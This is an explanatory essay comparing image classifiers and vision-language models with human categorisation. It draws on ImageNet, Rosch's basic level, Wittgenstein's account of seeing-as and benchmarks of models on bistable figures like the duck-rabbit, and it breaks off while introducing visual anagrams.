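# Do image classifiers categorise what they are shown as people do?

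## What does an image classifier do, and what would make it human-like?

An image classifier is a trained neural network that assigns an image one or more category labels from a set, such as "cat", "dog" and "lorry". Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, and hospitals use them to screen scans. Psychologists and philosophers studied how people sort what they see long before any machine could do it. Researchers have compared people with classifiers since 2012, when networks became good at naming the object in an ordinary photograph. Whether the two sort alike depends on what a classifier computes and on what "alike" means.

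A neural network that classifies images receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue, the grid contains 150,528 numbers. The first layer multiplies groups of these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. Some networks have eight layers, and others have more than a hundred. The intermediate results are called features.

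On the usual account, a classifier's features become more complex from layer to layer. The philosopher Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of colours and textures in the first layers, then fur, eyes and ears, then whole cats and cows. The network develops these features in training, without anyone programming them in. Some evidence supports this account. One research group looked for the image regions that most strongly activate single units in a network that classifies scenes, and found a unit for aeroplanes, though the network had only learned to distinguish places such as airfields and hangars. Räz doubts that this settles what the unit detects. It may respond to a "shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. Other units respond to mixtures that no human word covers, such as cats and cars together. A label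 such as "ear detector" is therefore a researcher's interpretation of what the unit does.

The last layer produces one score per label. Suppose there are three labels and the cat photograph gets 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for lorry. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

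| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 54.6 | 0.72 |
| dog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.27 |
| lorry | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| total | | 75.7 | 1.00 |

The 0.72 compares "cat" only with the other two labels, so it does not mean "72% sure that this is a cat". If the cat is replaced with random noise, like the static on an old television, the network still computes three scores and the softmax still turns them into outputs that sum to 1, because there is no output for "none of these". The outputs also depend only on the gaps between the scores, so scores of −6, −7 and −10 give the same outputs as 4, 3 and 0, even though the lower scores might seem to mean that the picture fits all three labels badly.

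Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how bad this gets. They fed random noise to a small network trained on handwritten digits, and its top output averaged 91%. For a network trained on ten kinds of small colour picture the figure was 77%. The same experiments also hold some good news for softmax. The top output tends to be lower for strange inputs than for familiar ones, so that if one picks a real digit and a noise image at random, the digit has the higher top output about 90% of the time. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports values from 75% to 99% for this kind of test, across a range of datasets and networks, where guessing would give 50%. So the outputs do carry information about whether an image is unfamiliar. They just aren't degrees of certainty. (Some classifiers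 score each label separately, so that a picture can get several labels or none. Softmax is the usual arrangement where each picture has one right answer.)

### Where the labels come from

Training sets the weights, which start out random. After the network processes a labelled image, a program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the output for the correct label. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that output, which is 0.33 for the cat above and would be 4.3 if the label had been "lorry". For the cat, the adjustment raises the cat score in proportion to 0.28, lowers the dog score in proportion to 0.27, and barely lowers the lorry score. The target is 1 for cat and 0 for everything else, so it doesn't mark a dog as a more sensible mistake than a lorry. A soft label, which is the spread of many people's judgements of one image, would. If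 the network scores cats and dogs close together, it is because the pictures are alike.

Much of the research uses labels from ImageNet, a collection that began in 2009 with over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Its most important part is a set of 1,000 categories for a yearly contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that they took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and searched the web for each category's names in several languages. They then showed the pictures to paid online workers with a definition, and asked whether each picture contained the thing defined. They kept a picture if a convincing majority voted yes. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, between 732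 and 1,300 per category. When the team rechecked 1,500 test images, they found only five wrong labels.

This procedure is accurate, but it doesn't record what people would have called the pictures, because the workers judged a name that someone else had proposed. Each image has one label, even if it shows both a cat and a flowerpot. The organisers let no category contain another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" category. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds, and only three categories of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. A classifier trained on this list cannot output "dog" for a spaniel, although a researcher can add up its outputs for all the breeds and treat the sum as its output for "dog".

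### Four designs

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image. Each unit in the early layers responds to only a small part of the image, and a patch of fur produces the same response wherever it appears. AlexNet, a network of this type, won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, tell this history and complain that vision scientists were still using AlexNet a decade later, when better models had long replaced it.

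*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of the built-in preference for neighbourhoods. It cuts the image into patches of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels (196 of them for the cat photograph), turns each patch into a list of numbers with a marker for its position, and lets every patch exchange information with every other at each layer. It has to learn from scratch how the patches lie in space. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 to 300 million images, it matched or beat them, and the best version labelled 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. Convolutional networks and vision transformers both end in a softmax over a fixed list of labels.

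CLIP, from OpenAI, does not use a fixed list of labels. It is a vision-language model, meaning that it takes both images and text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one turning images into lists of numbers and the other doing the same for text. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for all the other pairings in a batch of 32,768. To classify the cat, the user writes "A photo of a cat.", "A photo of a dog." and so on, computes each sentence's similarity to the image, and puts the similarities through a softmax. CLIP got 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching ResNet-50, a well-known convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's own training examples. The user can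 change the labels freely, but the outputs always sum to 1 over the list supplied, so if the list is "lorry" and "teapot", the cat will be classified as one or the other. The wording of the labels also matters. ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them.

Other vision-language models have no list of categories. They pass the processed image to a language model, which writes an answer. Depending on the question, the answer for one picture might be "a spaniel", "an animal" or "too blurred to tell". This makes them easier to compare with people, who don't answer from a list either. But the comparison is harder to interpret, because these models have learned from a lot of human writing, and a human-like answer may come more from that writing than from the picture.

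### How people do it

People categorise images quickly. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and asked volunteers to lift a finger if there was an animal. The volunteers were right about 96% of the time and took less than 400 milliseconds on average. When people name things, they usually pick a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "spaniel". Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this the basic level. Their students wrote down some 1,600 names for pictures of common objects, and all but 23 were at the basic level, although the students knew nearly all the more general and more specific names. In another experiment, students heard a name and then confirmed that a picture matched it. This took 535 milliseconds for basic names, 591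 for more general ones and 659 for more specific ones. Rosch's explanation is that the basic level is the most general one at which members of a category still share many properties, have similar outlines and call for similar movements. For example, people sit down on most chairs in the same way, but they have no common way of using all furniture.

The basic level may have more to do with naming than with seeing. Macé and colleagues' volunteers took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to pick out dogs or birds than to pick out animals, the reverse of Rosch's order, and *Ultra Rapid Object Categorization* also found that people were faster at the general level. Macé and colleagues point out that the studies with a basic-level advantage all involved words to some degree. But when the pictures included no other animals to rule out, their own volunteers picked out dogs as quickly as animals. Experience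 also shifts the level. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts categorise things in their own field just as quickly at the specific level as at the basic one.

All this depends on years of living among solid, moving, usable things. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* describes head-camera recordings in which infants saw faces for more than 15 minutes of every hour in their first three months, but for only about 6 by their first birthday. By then hands appeared more often than faces, and most were holding something. Toddlers hold objects, turn them and look at them for a long time, so they see many connected views of one thing. ImageNet offers a thousand or so unconnected photographs of different things for each category. The form of the experience seems to matter, at least for recognising one object from several sides. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised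 Object Learning*, networks that learned from what toddlers looked at in a 12-minute play session did this better than networks that learned from what adults looked at.

Whoever writes a pure classifier's label list chooses the level at which it names things, so whether models prefer basic-level names is mainly a question about vision-language models. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two small open models to describe the main subject of 28,250 images "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level word in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When the prompt asked the models to answer as an expert, the figures fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also use basic-level words less often. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired the human habit. If so, the habit is weaker than in Rosch's students, who were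 nearly unanimous in using basic-level words. The two results aren't strictly comparable, though, because the models' answers were counted by matching words, so a synonym or an error lowers the figure just as a broader word like "animal" would.

### Four senses of "human-like"

That last comparison was about the answers a model gives. A classifier could also be human-like if it made the same mistakes as people, relied on the same features of the image, or had the same abilities, such as seeing one figure in two ways. People who argue about whether networks "see like us" often mean different ones of these similarities.

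Suppose a person and a network each label 900 out of 1,000 photographs correctly. Both are 90% accurate, whether they fail on the same 100 photographs or on entirely different ones. If their failures were unrelated, about 10 would coincide. Researchers therefore also measure error consistency, which is how much the errors overlap beyond what the accuracies predict. More accurate models don't necessarily make more human-like errors. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared people's estimates of distance with those of 69 models that judge the same spots from a single picture. The most human-like models had middling accuracy, and the most accurate ones resembled one another. Estimating distance is a different task from categorising, but I think the same reasoning applies. Any two accurate observers will agree on the right answers, however they reach them, so researchers need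 to compare their errors to tell them apart.

Two observers can make the same mistakes without using the same features. An observer who relies on outlines and one who relies on fur will both fail on a photograph that is too dark. Shared correct answers are even weaker evidence of shared features. Wichmann and Geirhos describe BagNet, a network designed to use only small local patches of an image, with no record of how they fit together. It cannot encode the overall shape of a cat, yet it behaved much like several standard networks on ImageNet.

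Relying on the same features as people would not give a network the same abilities. Someone who recognises a cat can also call it an animal, expect it to run away, and see a cat's face in a cloud. Most experiments deliberately leave these abilities out. Wichmann and Geirhos restrict their comparison to core object recognition, the quick and effortless sorting of objects into everyday categories. In their own experiments, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, to limit the help they could get from slower thinking. This is fair to the networks, but it tests only a small part of what people do with categories.

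People can also share the same abilities and give different answers. A birdwatcher writes "dunnock" where a novice writes "bird", and nobody concludes that one of them lacks the human way of categorising. Conversely, a classifier shown the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit might output 0.5 for each, and so match a crowd in which half the people answer "duck". But each person in that crowd sees one animal at a time and can usually switch to the other. This is a case of seeing-as, which means seeing a thing under one description rather than another. We cannot tell from two fixed numbers whether anything in the network corresponds to the switch.

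## What is it to see something as something?

Most philosophical work on seeing-as goes back to about twenty pages by Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. They are in Part II, section xi, of *Philosophical Investigations*, which his editors published in 1953, two years after he died. Schroeder (2024), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, dates Wittgenstein's most intense work on the subject to 1946–49 and says he selected these remarks from a much larger stock in 1949. The remarks are short, and in many of them he argues with an imagined opponent or asks a question without answering it. He wrote that he only wanted to help readers who run into difficulties with psychological concepts, not to classify those concepts. He therefore gives examples and distinctions, and anyone who wants a theory from him has to piece it together.

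Wittgenstein starts with two uses of the word "see". If someone asks what you see, you can describe it or draw it. But you can also say that you see a likeness between two faces. Another person could look at the same faces just as clearly, and draw both of them accurately, without noticing that they are alike. When the likeness does strike that person, the faces look different. He writes, "I see that it has not changed; and yet I see it differently." He calls this experience noticing an aspect.

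His best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing he took from the psychologist Joseph Jastrow. Two long shapes at one side can be either the duck's bill or the rabbit's ears. Suppose a woman has only ever taken it for a rabbit. If you ask her what it is, she says "a rabbit", and she might explain by pointing to other pictures of rabbits or talking about how rabbits live. She wouldn't say "I'm seeing it as a rabbit", because it hasn't occurred to her that she could see it another way. Similarly, nobody at dinner sees a fork "as" a fork. But someone who knows the drawing could say that she is seeing it as a rabbit. Wittgenstein calls her condition the continuous seeing of an aspect. If the duck suddenly appears to her and she exclaims "Now it's a duck!", he calls that the dawning of an aspect.

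A person can see both aspects of the duck-rabbit without ever seeing one change to the other. Wittgenstein imagines the figure hidden in a tangle of lines. A man finds a rabbit's head there one day and a duck's head on a later day, without realising that it is the same figure. According to Wittgenstein, seeing the aspect change brings a surprise that recognising each animal separately doesn't.

What has changed when the duck appears? If the woman had copied the drawing exactly before and after, her two copies would be identical. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see wholes, had an answer. One of them, Wolfgang Köhler, held that we really see how a scene is organised, as well as its separate parts. Wittgenstein read Köhler closely, as Dinishak describes in *Köhler, Wittgenstein, and the Live Bonds of Dynamical Reality*, and objected to putting organisation on a level with colour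 and shape. People can show colours and shapes in a copy, but to show the rabbit aspect they have to point to something else, such as other pictures of rabbits.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a copy preserves the lines that cause the experience, and a viewer can organise it in the same two ways as the original. Identical copies therefore don't show that the experiences had the same organisation. Snowdon, in *Wittgenstein on Seeing as; Some Issues* (2020), also finds Wittgenstein's criticisms of Köhler and others "not uniformly cogent". The observation about copies still matters for testing seeing-as, because even a detailed and accurate record of the picture doesn't show which aspect the viewer saw.

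### Between seeing and thinking

Wittgenstein is inclined to deny that the woman sees the same thing throughout and merely interprets it differently. Interpreting is something people do, and it involves forming hypotheses, which may prove false. If you take a smudge on a photograph for a ship, you may learn that it was a thumbprint. But you wouldn't have to take back "I'm seeing this as a duck" on learning that the artist had meant a rabbit, because it isn't a guess about the drawing. Wittgenstein compares it with "I am seeing bright red", which also describes a state the speaker is in. He warns, however, that we shouldn't assume we already know what a "state of seeing" is.

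Aspect-seeing also differs from making a mistake. In *Embracing the In-Betweenness of Aspect-Perception's Normative and Evaluative Dimensions*, Dinishak gives the example of someone who mistakes a bird for a plane. We say that he sees the bird as a plane, but he says "It's a plane!" and believes it. By contrast, a child who uses a banana as a telephone knows that it is a banana. Accuracy is therefore not the main standard for aspect-seeing, although a figure limits what it can be seen as. It would make little sense to order someone to see the duck-rabbit as a turtle. If a person claimed to see it as a skunk, Dinishak would want to hear which parts of the drawing corresponded to which parts of the skunk.

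Other features put aspect-seeing closer to thinking. People can try to see an aspect, and can ask others to see it. It makes sense to say "Now see the figure like this", but not "Now see this leaf green". Wittgenstein therefore says that aspects, like mental images, are subject to the will. Baz, in *Wittgenstein on Aspect Perception*, points out that outside the laboratory aspects usually come uninvited, and sometimes even against our will. On this reading, aspects are subject to the will because it makes sense to try to see one, or to ask someone else to, even if the attempt fails.

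Aspect-seeing may also depend on what a person has learned. Unlike having a toothache, seeing the duck-rabbit in both ways requires knowing what ducks and rabbits look like. Seeing first one corner of a triangle as its apex and then another requires being able to work with the ideas of apex and base, which Wittgenstein calls the "mastery of a technique". The requirement varies from figure to figure. Seeing a plain triangle as an object that has fallen over takes imagination. At the other extreme, the double cross requires no familiarity with any kind of thing. In this figure, a black cross and a white cross fit together, so that one can see either as lying on a background of the other colour. Wittgenstein thinks a child could report the two aspects before learning to talk, by pointing first to a separate black cross and then to a white one.

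In his most compressed remark on the subject, he says that the aspect that dawns is an "internal relation" between the object and other objects, whereas the colour and shape someone sees are normally the object's own. An external relation, such as lying next to a teapot, could change without changing the look of the drawing. But seeing the drawing as a rabbit involves seeing it as belonging with rabbits, and without that relation no rabbit aspect remains. The same is true of the likeness between two faces, which you can't find by studying one of them alone. This is why knowledge of other things matters so much to seeing an aspect, and also why the experience isn't simply knowledge. The woman could have learned from a book that the drawing also shows a duck, and still have waited for the duck to appear.

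Wittgenstein says that the flashing of an aspect seems "half visual experience, half thought". In other notes from the same years, which Dinishak quotes, he places the concept of noticing an aspect between seeing and thinking because it resembles both. A person's eyes have to be open to see a likeness, but not to imagine one. But when two people with equally good eyesight look at the same faces in the same light, only one of them may see the likeness. Dinishak thinks that questions like "Is it really seeing?" lead people to give a yes or no answer that the subject doesn't allow. On her reading, Wittgenstein was satisfied with saying in what respects it is seeing and in what respects it isn't.

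Wittgenstein imagines an explanation in which the eyes keep scanning a figure along one path, and the aspect changes when they jump to another. To someone who says this proves that noticing an aspect is a kind of seeing, he replies that they have introduced a new, physiological test for seeing, which can hide the old problem but can't solve it. He doesn't doubt that there is an explanation to be found, and he allows that it might account for a good deal, such as why nobody can see a drawing of a cube as two prisms passing through each other. But to discover which eye movements go with seeing the duck, a scientist must already be able to tell when people see the duck, and for that the scientist relies on what they say and do. Similarly, a pattern of activity that flips back and forth in a brain or an artificial network could be part of the explanation of an aspect change, but only other evidence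 could show that an aspect had changed.

### Aspect-blindness

To find out what aspect-seeing adds, Wittgenstein imagines a person who can't do it and decides what that person should still be able to do. He calls the condition aspect-blindness. Asked to pick out the figures that contain a black cross, the aspect-blind man includes the double cross, and he can do the same for a white cross. But he never sees the aspects change, and never says "Now it's a black cross on a white ground!"

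The aspect-blind man can recognise that a drawing represents a cube, as an engineer might read a working drawing, but it doesn't jump from one orientation to the other for him. Wittgenstein concludes that he would have an "altogether different relationship to pictures from ours", and compares his condition to the lack of a musical ear. Wittgenstein doesn't settle whether the man would also miss the likeness between two faces, but says he ought at least to be able to follow an order to bring something that looks like a given sample.

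So the aspect-blind man can sort things by what they contain as well as anyone else, and a test of that ability alone would miss what he lacks. This doesn't settle whether an image classifier is in his position, because Wittgenstein assumes that the man is otherwise an ordinary human being. Wittgenstein was mainly interested in a parallel with language. Most people can say the word "till" and mean it as a verb, and most find that a word turns into mere sound if they repeat it ten times. Someone who had neither experience might still use words perfectly well, and Wittgenstein wanted to know what that person would be missing.

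Dinishak separates two conditions that the same name could cover. Some people might see the duck on one occasion and the rabbit on another, and know that the drawing allows both, but never experience the switch. Others might be unable to experience any aspect lighting up. An aspect can also light up without replacing another. In a well-known puzzle picture, for example, viewers see a mass of black splotches and then suddenly a Dalmatian sniffing the ground. A person with the second condition would go on seeing splotches.

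Some real people may come close to the first description. In *Wittgenstein, Seeing-As, and Novelty*, Child cites experiments by developmental psychologists which suggest that young children pass through such a stage. They see the duck-rabbit as a rabbit among pictures of rabbits and as a duck among pictures of ducks. But they can't see it change, and while they see a rabbit they won't accept that it could be anything else. Child adds that this depends on having understood the data correctly. Dinishak mentions studies in which bilingual children reversed ambiguous figures more readily than other children, and others in which autistic people reversed them at different rates from non-autistic people. Baz writes that many autistic people can't bring about such shifts for themselves, but this goes beyond the evidence if Dinishak is right that researchers haven't agreed on how to understand these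 differences.

### How much of seeing is seeing-as?

Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether he was describing an unusual experience or the normal way of seeing. Mulhall (1990), in *On Being in the World*, holds that the dawning of an aspect matters mainly as a sign of continuous aspect perception, which is much more common. On his account, people normally take a picture of a rabbit for a rabbit picture at once and respond to it accordingly, without first seeing lines and colours and working out what they mean. They grasp words, tools and other people just as directly. For Mulhall this distinguishes how humans deal with things from how automata do. If so, people are seeing something as something almost whenever they look at anything. Some philosophers hold on other grounds that all perception is perception-as, but Mulhall's claim is also about what Wittgenstein meant.

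Baz (2000), in *What's the Point of Seeing Aspects?*, replies that Wittgenstein mentions the "continuous seeing" of an aspect only once in the section, and that what he describes there is an ordinary report, in which the woman who says "a rabbit" is telling us what she knows to be in front of her. Baz doesn't think her lack of hesitation shows otherwise. Someone who is asked over the phone where she is can say immediately that she is sitting at her computer, and nobody would conclude that she is having a special visual experience of it. For Baz, aspects only dawn, and they fade once a person is no longer occupied with the object in a particular way. He compares continuously seeing an aspect to continuously falling in love with the same person, which is different from loving that person all one's life.

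Baz also thinks that the duck-rabbit has misled people. A triangle or a letter M has several aspects, but we pass such things every day without seeing them under any particular one. If you ask me which way the letter F faces, it may strike me that it faces right, but that doesn't mean I had always seen it that way. Most of the aspects that matter to people don't come in pairs, either. His examples include the slyness of a smile and a hospital corridor that suddenly strikes a patient as tragic and beautiful. People mention such aspects to share them with someone who can already see the smile or the corridor.

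Child's position lies between these two and fits the text better than either. Wittgenstein plainly has a broad notion of seeing-as, since he allows that a person who has only ever seen the rabbit is seeing the figure as a rabbit. But Mulhall can't treat dawning as just a vivid instance of it. In an aspect switch, the viewer's experience changes from rabbit to duck, and the viewer also experiences the change, aware that something is altering while something stays the same. Nothing like this happens when a person calmly sees a mug as a mug. Dinishak takes up Child's distinction, and she too warns against treating reversals of ambiguous figures as the standard case. In her view, "aspect-perception" covers a mixed collection of related experiences.

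Evidence bears on part of the dispute. In a later essay, which Child quotes, Mulhall says that someone who can't see a drawing of a cube first one way and then the other can't continuously see it as a cube either way. Baz thinks that even an aspect-blind person could do what Wittgenstein calls continuous seeing. The children who see a duck or a rabbit depending on the surroundings, but never see the picture switch, seem to count against Mulhall. He could answer that they only recognise what the picture shows, and don't see it as a rabbit in his sense. The children would name the picture the same way on either account, so a psychologist would have to look at how they treat it to decide between the two.

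### What a test could look for

Wittgenstein tells his readers to stop examining their own experience and consider how they would judge another person. Several of his examples would work as tests, though he wasn't designing experiments.

It is easiest to establish whether both readings of a figure are available to the subject. To find out how someone sees the cube drawing, Wittgenstein suggests asking for a model as well as a copy, and the person needn't know why. With the double cross, pointing is enough. The aspect-blind man would pass these tests, so passing them shows only recognition.

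The readings should also come one at a time. People can know that the drawing is a duck-rabbit, and say so, but they don't see it as a duck and as a rabbit at once. Dinishak notes that the same lines are a bill when the whole is a duck and ears when the whole is a rabbit. An experimenter can therefore ask, for example, what the long shapes are and which way the animal is looking, and the answers should all fit one animal. If a subject answers "duck" and then describes the ears, it may only be listing what the lines could stand for.

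The reading should also be able to switch while the picture stays the same. Psychologists distinguish spontaneous reversals, which happen before anyone has told the viewer what the alternatives are, from those that need a prompt. Spontaneous reversals are better evidence, because a prompt supplies the second answer. But a subject that picked "duck" or "rabbit" at random would seem to switch too, so the questions about parts have to be repeated after each change.

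Context and instruction should also influence the reading. Rabbits around the figure should favour the rabbit, and "try to see the duck" should help a viewer who is able to see it. As a control, the experimenter can ask for a turtle, since a subject that reports one as readily as a duck is responding to the request and very little to the figure. All of these measures apply to both people and models, and researchers have tried some of them on models that look at ambiguous pictures. They apply less well to the aspects that interest Baz, which have no second reading to switch to. A puzzle picture like the Dalmatian would partly test these, since the viewer's description should change abruptly from splotches to a dog.

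The experience of change is much harder to test for. A machine could store the picture, confirm that no line has moved and report that its answer is now different, but this would leave open whether it had experienced the change. With people we rely on the exclamation, the tone of voice and the look on the face, which Wittgenstein calls "fine shades of behaviour". These are good evidence because they fit with everything else a person does, including how that person treats pictures, faces and jokes. A vision-language model has learned from human writing, so it could produce "Now it's a rabbit!" at the right point whether or not it had experienced any change.

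## What do image models do with pictures that can be seen in two ways?

Psychologists call the duck-rabbit a bistable figure, meaning that it can be seen in two incompatible ways and that people normally see only one at a time. Other well-known examples are the Necker cube, a wireframe that can be a cube seen from above or from below; Rubin's vase, whose edges can also be two faces in profile; and a drawing of a woman who looks either young or old. Since the picture stays the same when the reading changes, experimenters can use these figures to test a machine for some of the marks of aspect-seeing, but they first need to know how people see them.

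People who keep looking at a bistable figure see it switch spontaneously between its two readings. With the Necker cube, each reading lasts a few seconds, according to *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements*. The switch may happen because the nerve connections behind the current reading tire and the other reading takes over, or because of random noise in the brain. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024) summarise these explanations in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* and add that people can partly control the switching through attention and motivation.

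Most people shown the duck-rabbit drawing see the duck first. Wiseman and Watt (2025), in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, asked 300 people what they saw first, and 213 chose the duck and 85 the rabbit. But the more common answer can change with the season. IFLScience reports that Peter Brugger and Susanne Brugger showed the drawing to 265 people at the entrance to Zurich Zoo at Easter and to 276 in October. Most of the October visitors saw a bird, while at Easter the most common answer was a bunny. However, the study compared different people on only two days and recorded what they called the drawing, so Easter may have affected which word came to mind more than what they saw.

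Other experiments make it more likely that context affects seeing itself. In *See what you want to see* (2006), people looked at a figure that could be the letter B or the number 13, after learning that one of these would bring them something they wanted. They tended to report seeing the one that would. Eye tracking and other indirect measures supported their reports, and they were aware of only one reading at the time.

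The drawing's orientation also matters. Moreno Sánchez, Aznar Casanova and Torro Alves (2016), in *How does the mind handle uncertainty in ambiguous figures?*, briefly showed people 17 rotations of an ambiguous figure and found that turning it made their answers gradually more or less certain. When the figure was most uncertain, the observer and the context had more influence than the figure's physical properties. Where people look also varies with their reading. In eye-tracking data that Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) use for comparison in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, people looked more at the area around the rabbit's mouth for the rabbit reading and more at the beak for the duck reading. When two copies of the duck-rabbit are side by side, many people can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, but telling them "duck eats rabbit" helps.

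### Classifiers and blended animals

A pure image classifier always gives the same outputs for a given picture, so it can't do much of the switching between interpretations that people do. Researchers can still gradually alter a picture that can be seen as either of two animals, to see where the classifier's answer changes from one animal to the other and whether people's answers change at the same point.

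Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, tested eight classifiers trained on ImageNet. They made 300 pictures with an image generator that works from a numerical encoding of a text prompt, mixing the encodings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". People were equally likely to give either answer when the mixture was 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on how strongly the prompt guided the generator. The classifiers reached this point at between 36% and 46%, so they switched to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit than people did. Most of them also switched more sharply as the proportion changed. Vision transformers and convolutional networks gave similar results, except for AlexNet, the oldest of the eight,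 which switched much more gradually than people when the prompt guided the generator strongly. With mixtures of elephants and rabbits, people's switching point was again closer to an equal mixture, although the classifiers' biases were smaller than with ducks and rabbits.

ImageNet's labels may account for part of the difference. None of them is simply "duck", so Hu and colleagues averaged the outputs for "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" and compared the result with the average for two kinds of rabbit and the hare. An ordinary-looking duck might raise the output for some other bird, which would bias the comparison towards rabbit.

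The experiment also provides little evidence about whether classifiers see one animal at a time. The classifiers produced proportions, and the researchers' program turned each proportion into a single answer by a weighted coin toss, repeating this 19 times to imitate 19 participants. The choice of one animal therefore came from the coin toss rather than the classifiers. A picture from the middle of the range also may not be bistable. It might look like a clear duck that becomes a clear rabbit, or like an odd creature that is neither.

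### The first benchmarks for vision-language models

Panagopoulou and colleagues built the first benchmark of bistable images for vision-language models. They collected 29 images and tested 12 models from six families. Five of the families write sentences, and the sixth is CLIP. The researchers gave each model an image and its two possible labels, and calculated the probability the model assigned to each label. They repeated this with brighter, darker, tinted and rotated versions of the image, and with different wordings of the question.

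Most models strongly preferred one label for most images. They favoured the two faces in Rubin's vase, the cube seen from above and the duck in the duck-rabbit. When asked to describe the duck-rabbit freely, every model that could write a description described a duck. This agrees with the majority of Wiseman and Watt's participants. The models agreed less well with those participants on Rubin's vase, where 180 people saw the vase first and 103 saw the faces.

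Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on any model except CLIP and, to a lesser extent, one other. Rotating the pictures had more effect. Changing the wording could have a large effect, particularly on CLIP and the BLIP family. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the language model attached to the image network largely determines which interpretation is favoured. As further evidence, they found that models trained on the same images and captions but containing different language models had almost opposite preferences for some pictures.

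One of their observations casts doubt on all these preferences. When the tint or brightness reached its maximum, the picture became a single flat colour, yet most models still preferred the same label as before. No duck or rabbit remained in those pictures, so the preference must have come from the words. The scoring method makes this likely, because a common word is more probable than a rare one whatever the picture shows. For one image, which can be seen as either a grimacing face or a beggar, the researchers replaced "beggar" with "panhandler" and the models shifted dramatically towards the face. They think this happened because "panhandler" is the less familiar word, which would mean the shift had nothing to do with how the models process faces.

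The comparison with people used only three students, who said which reading of each image they saw first. Their answers had little in common with the models' preferences. A better comparison used eight versions of Rubin's vase that an earlier team had shown to 70 people. In two of the versions the two faces differed from each other, and people favoured the faces. In two others the faces joined up into a continuous background, and people favoured the vase. The models preferred the faces in the first two versions, but they also preferred them in versions with matching faces, and never shifted to the vase. This is good evidence that the arrangement of figure and background, which guides people's reading of this image, did not guide the models' answers.

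A much larger benchmark, AmbiBench, followed in 2026. Ma and colleagues assembled it, and it has 2,238 ambiguous images according to Agate's *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026). Besides bistable figures, the dataset's description, *AmbiBench Metadata*, lists camouflaged animals, colour and geometric illusions, moving images and several other kinds. The reference answer for a bistable image can be a pair such as "duck; rabbit", so a model can score well by listing both animals, while a person who honestly reports seeing a duck gives an incomplete answer. The score measures whether both readings are available, but not whether they come one at a time.

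Ma and colleagues also raised the accuracy of a small model, InternVL3-2B, from 29% to 42% by strengthening some of its attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between positions in its input. They called the strengthened heads "perceptual-switch heads". The higher accuracy shows only that the model gave more of the expected answers, not that it went through anything like the flip that people experience, as the name suggests.

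### Famous figures and new ones

The duck-rabbit is more than a century old, and many web pages show it next to an explanation. A model trained on the web may have learned what people write about the picture, and could answer from that text with little use of the image. This is probably the most serious problem for experiments that use the classic figures.

Some other famous illusions make two equal things look unequal. A model that has learned the explanation will answer "equal", but it may still answer "equal" after someone has made one of the two plainly bigger. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested models with fake illusions, which resemble the famous ones but lack the illusory effect. Takatsuki and colleagues cite this among several studies in which models answered as if the illusion were there. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, report that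 models often give the right answer for a classic illusion and then repeat it when the experimenters have inverted the relevant part of the picture, although people find the change obvious.

To get around this, researchers need ambiguous pictures that no model can have been trained on. In *Visual Anagrams*, Geng, Park and Owens (2023) present a way to produce many of them. A visual anagram is a picture that shows something different when it is turned, flipped or rearranged. Their method uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Normally such a generator starts from random static. At each step it uses a text prompt to estimate the noise in the current picture and removes some of it, until a clean picture is left.

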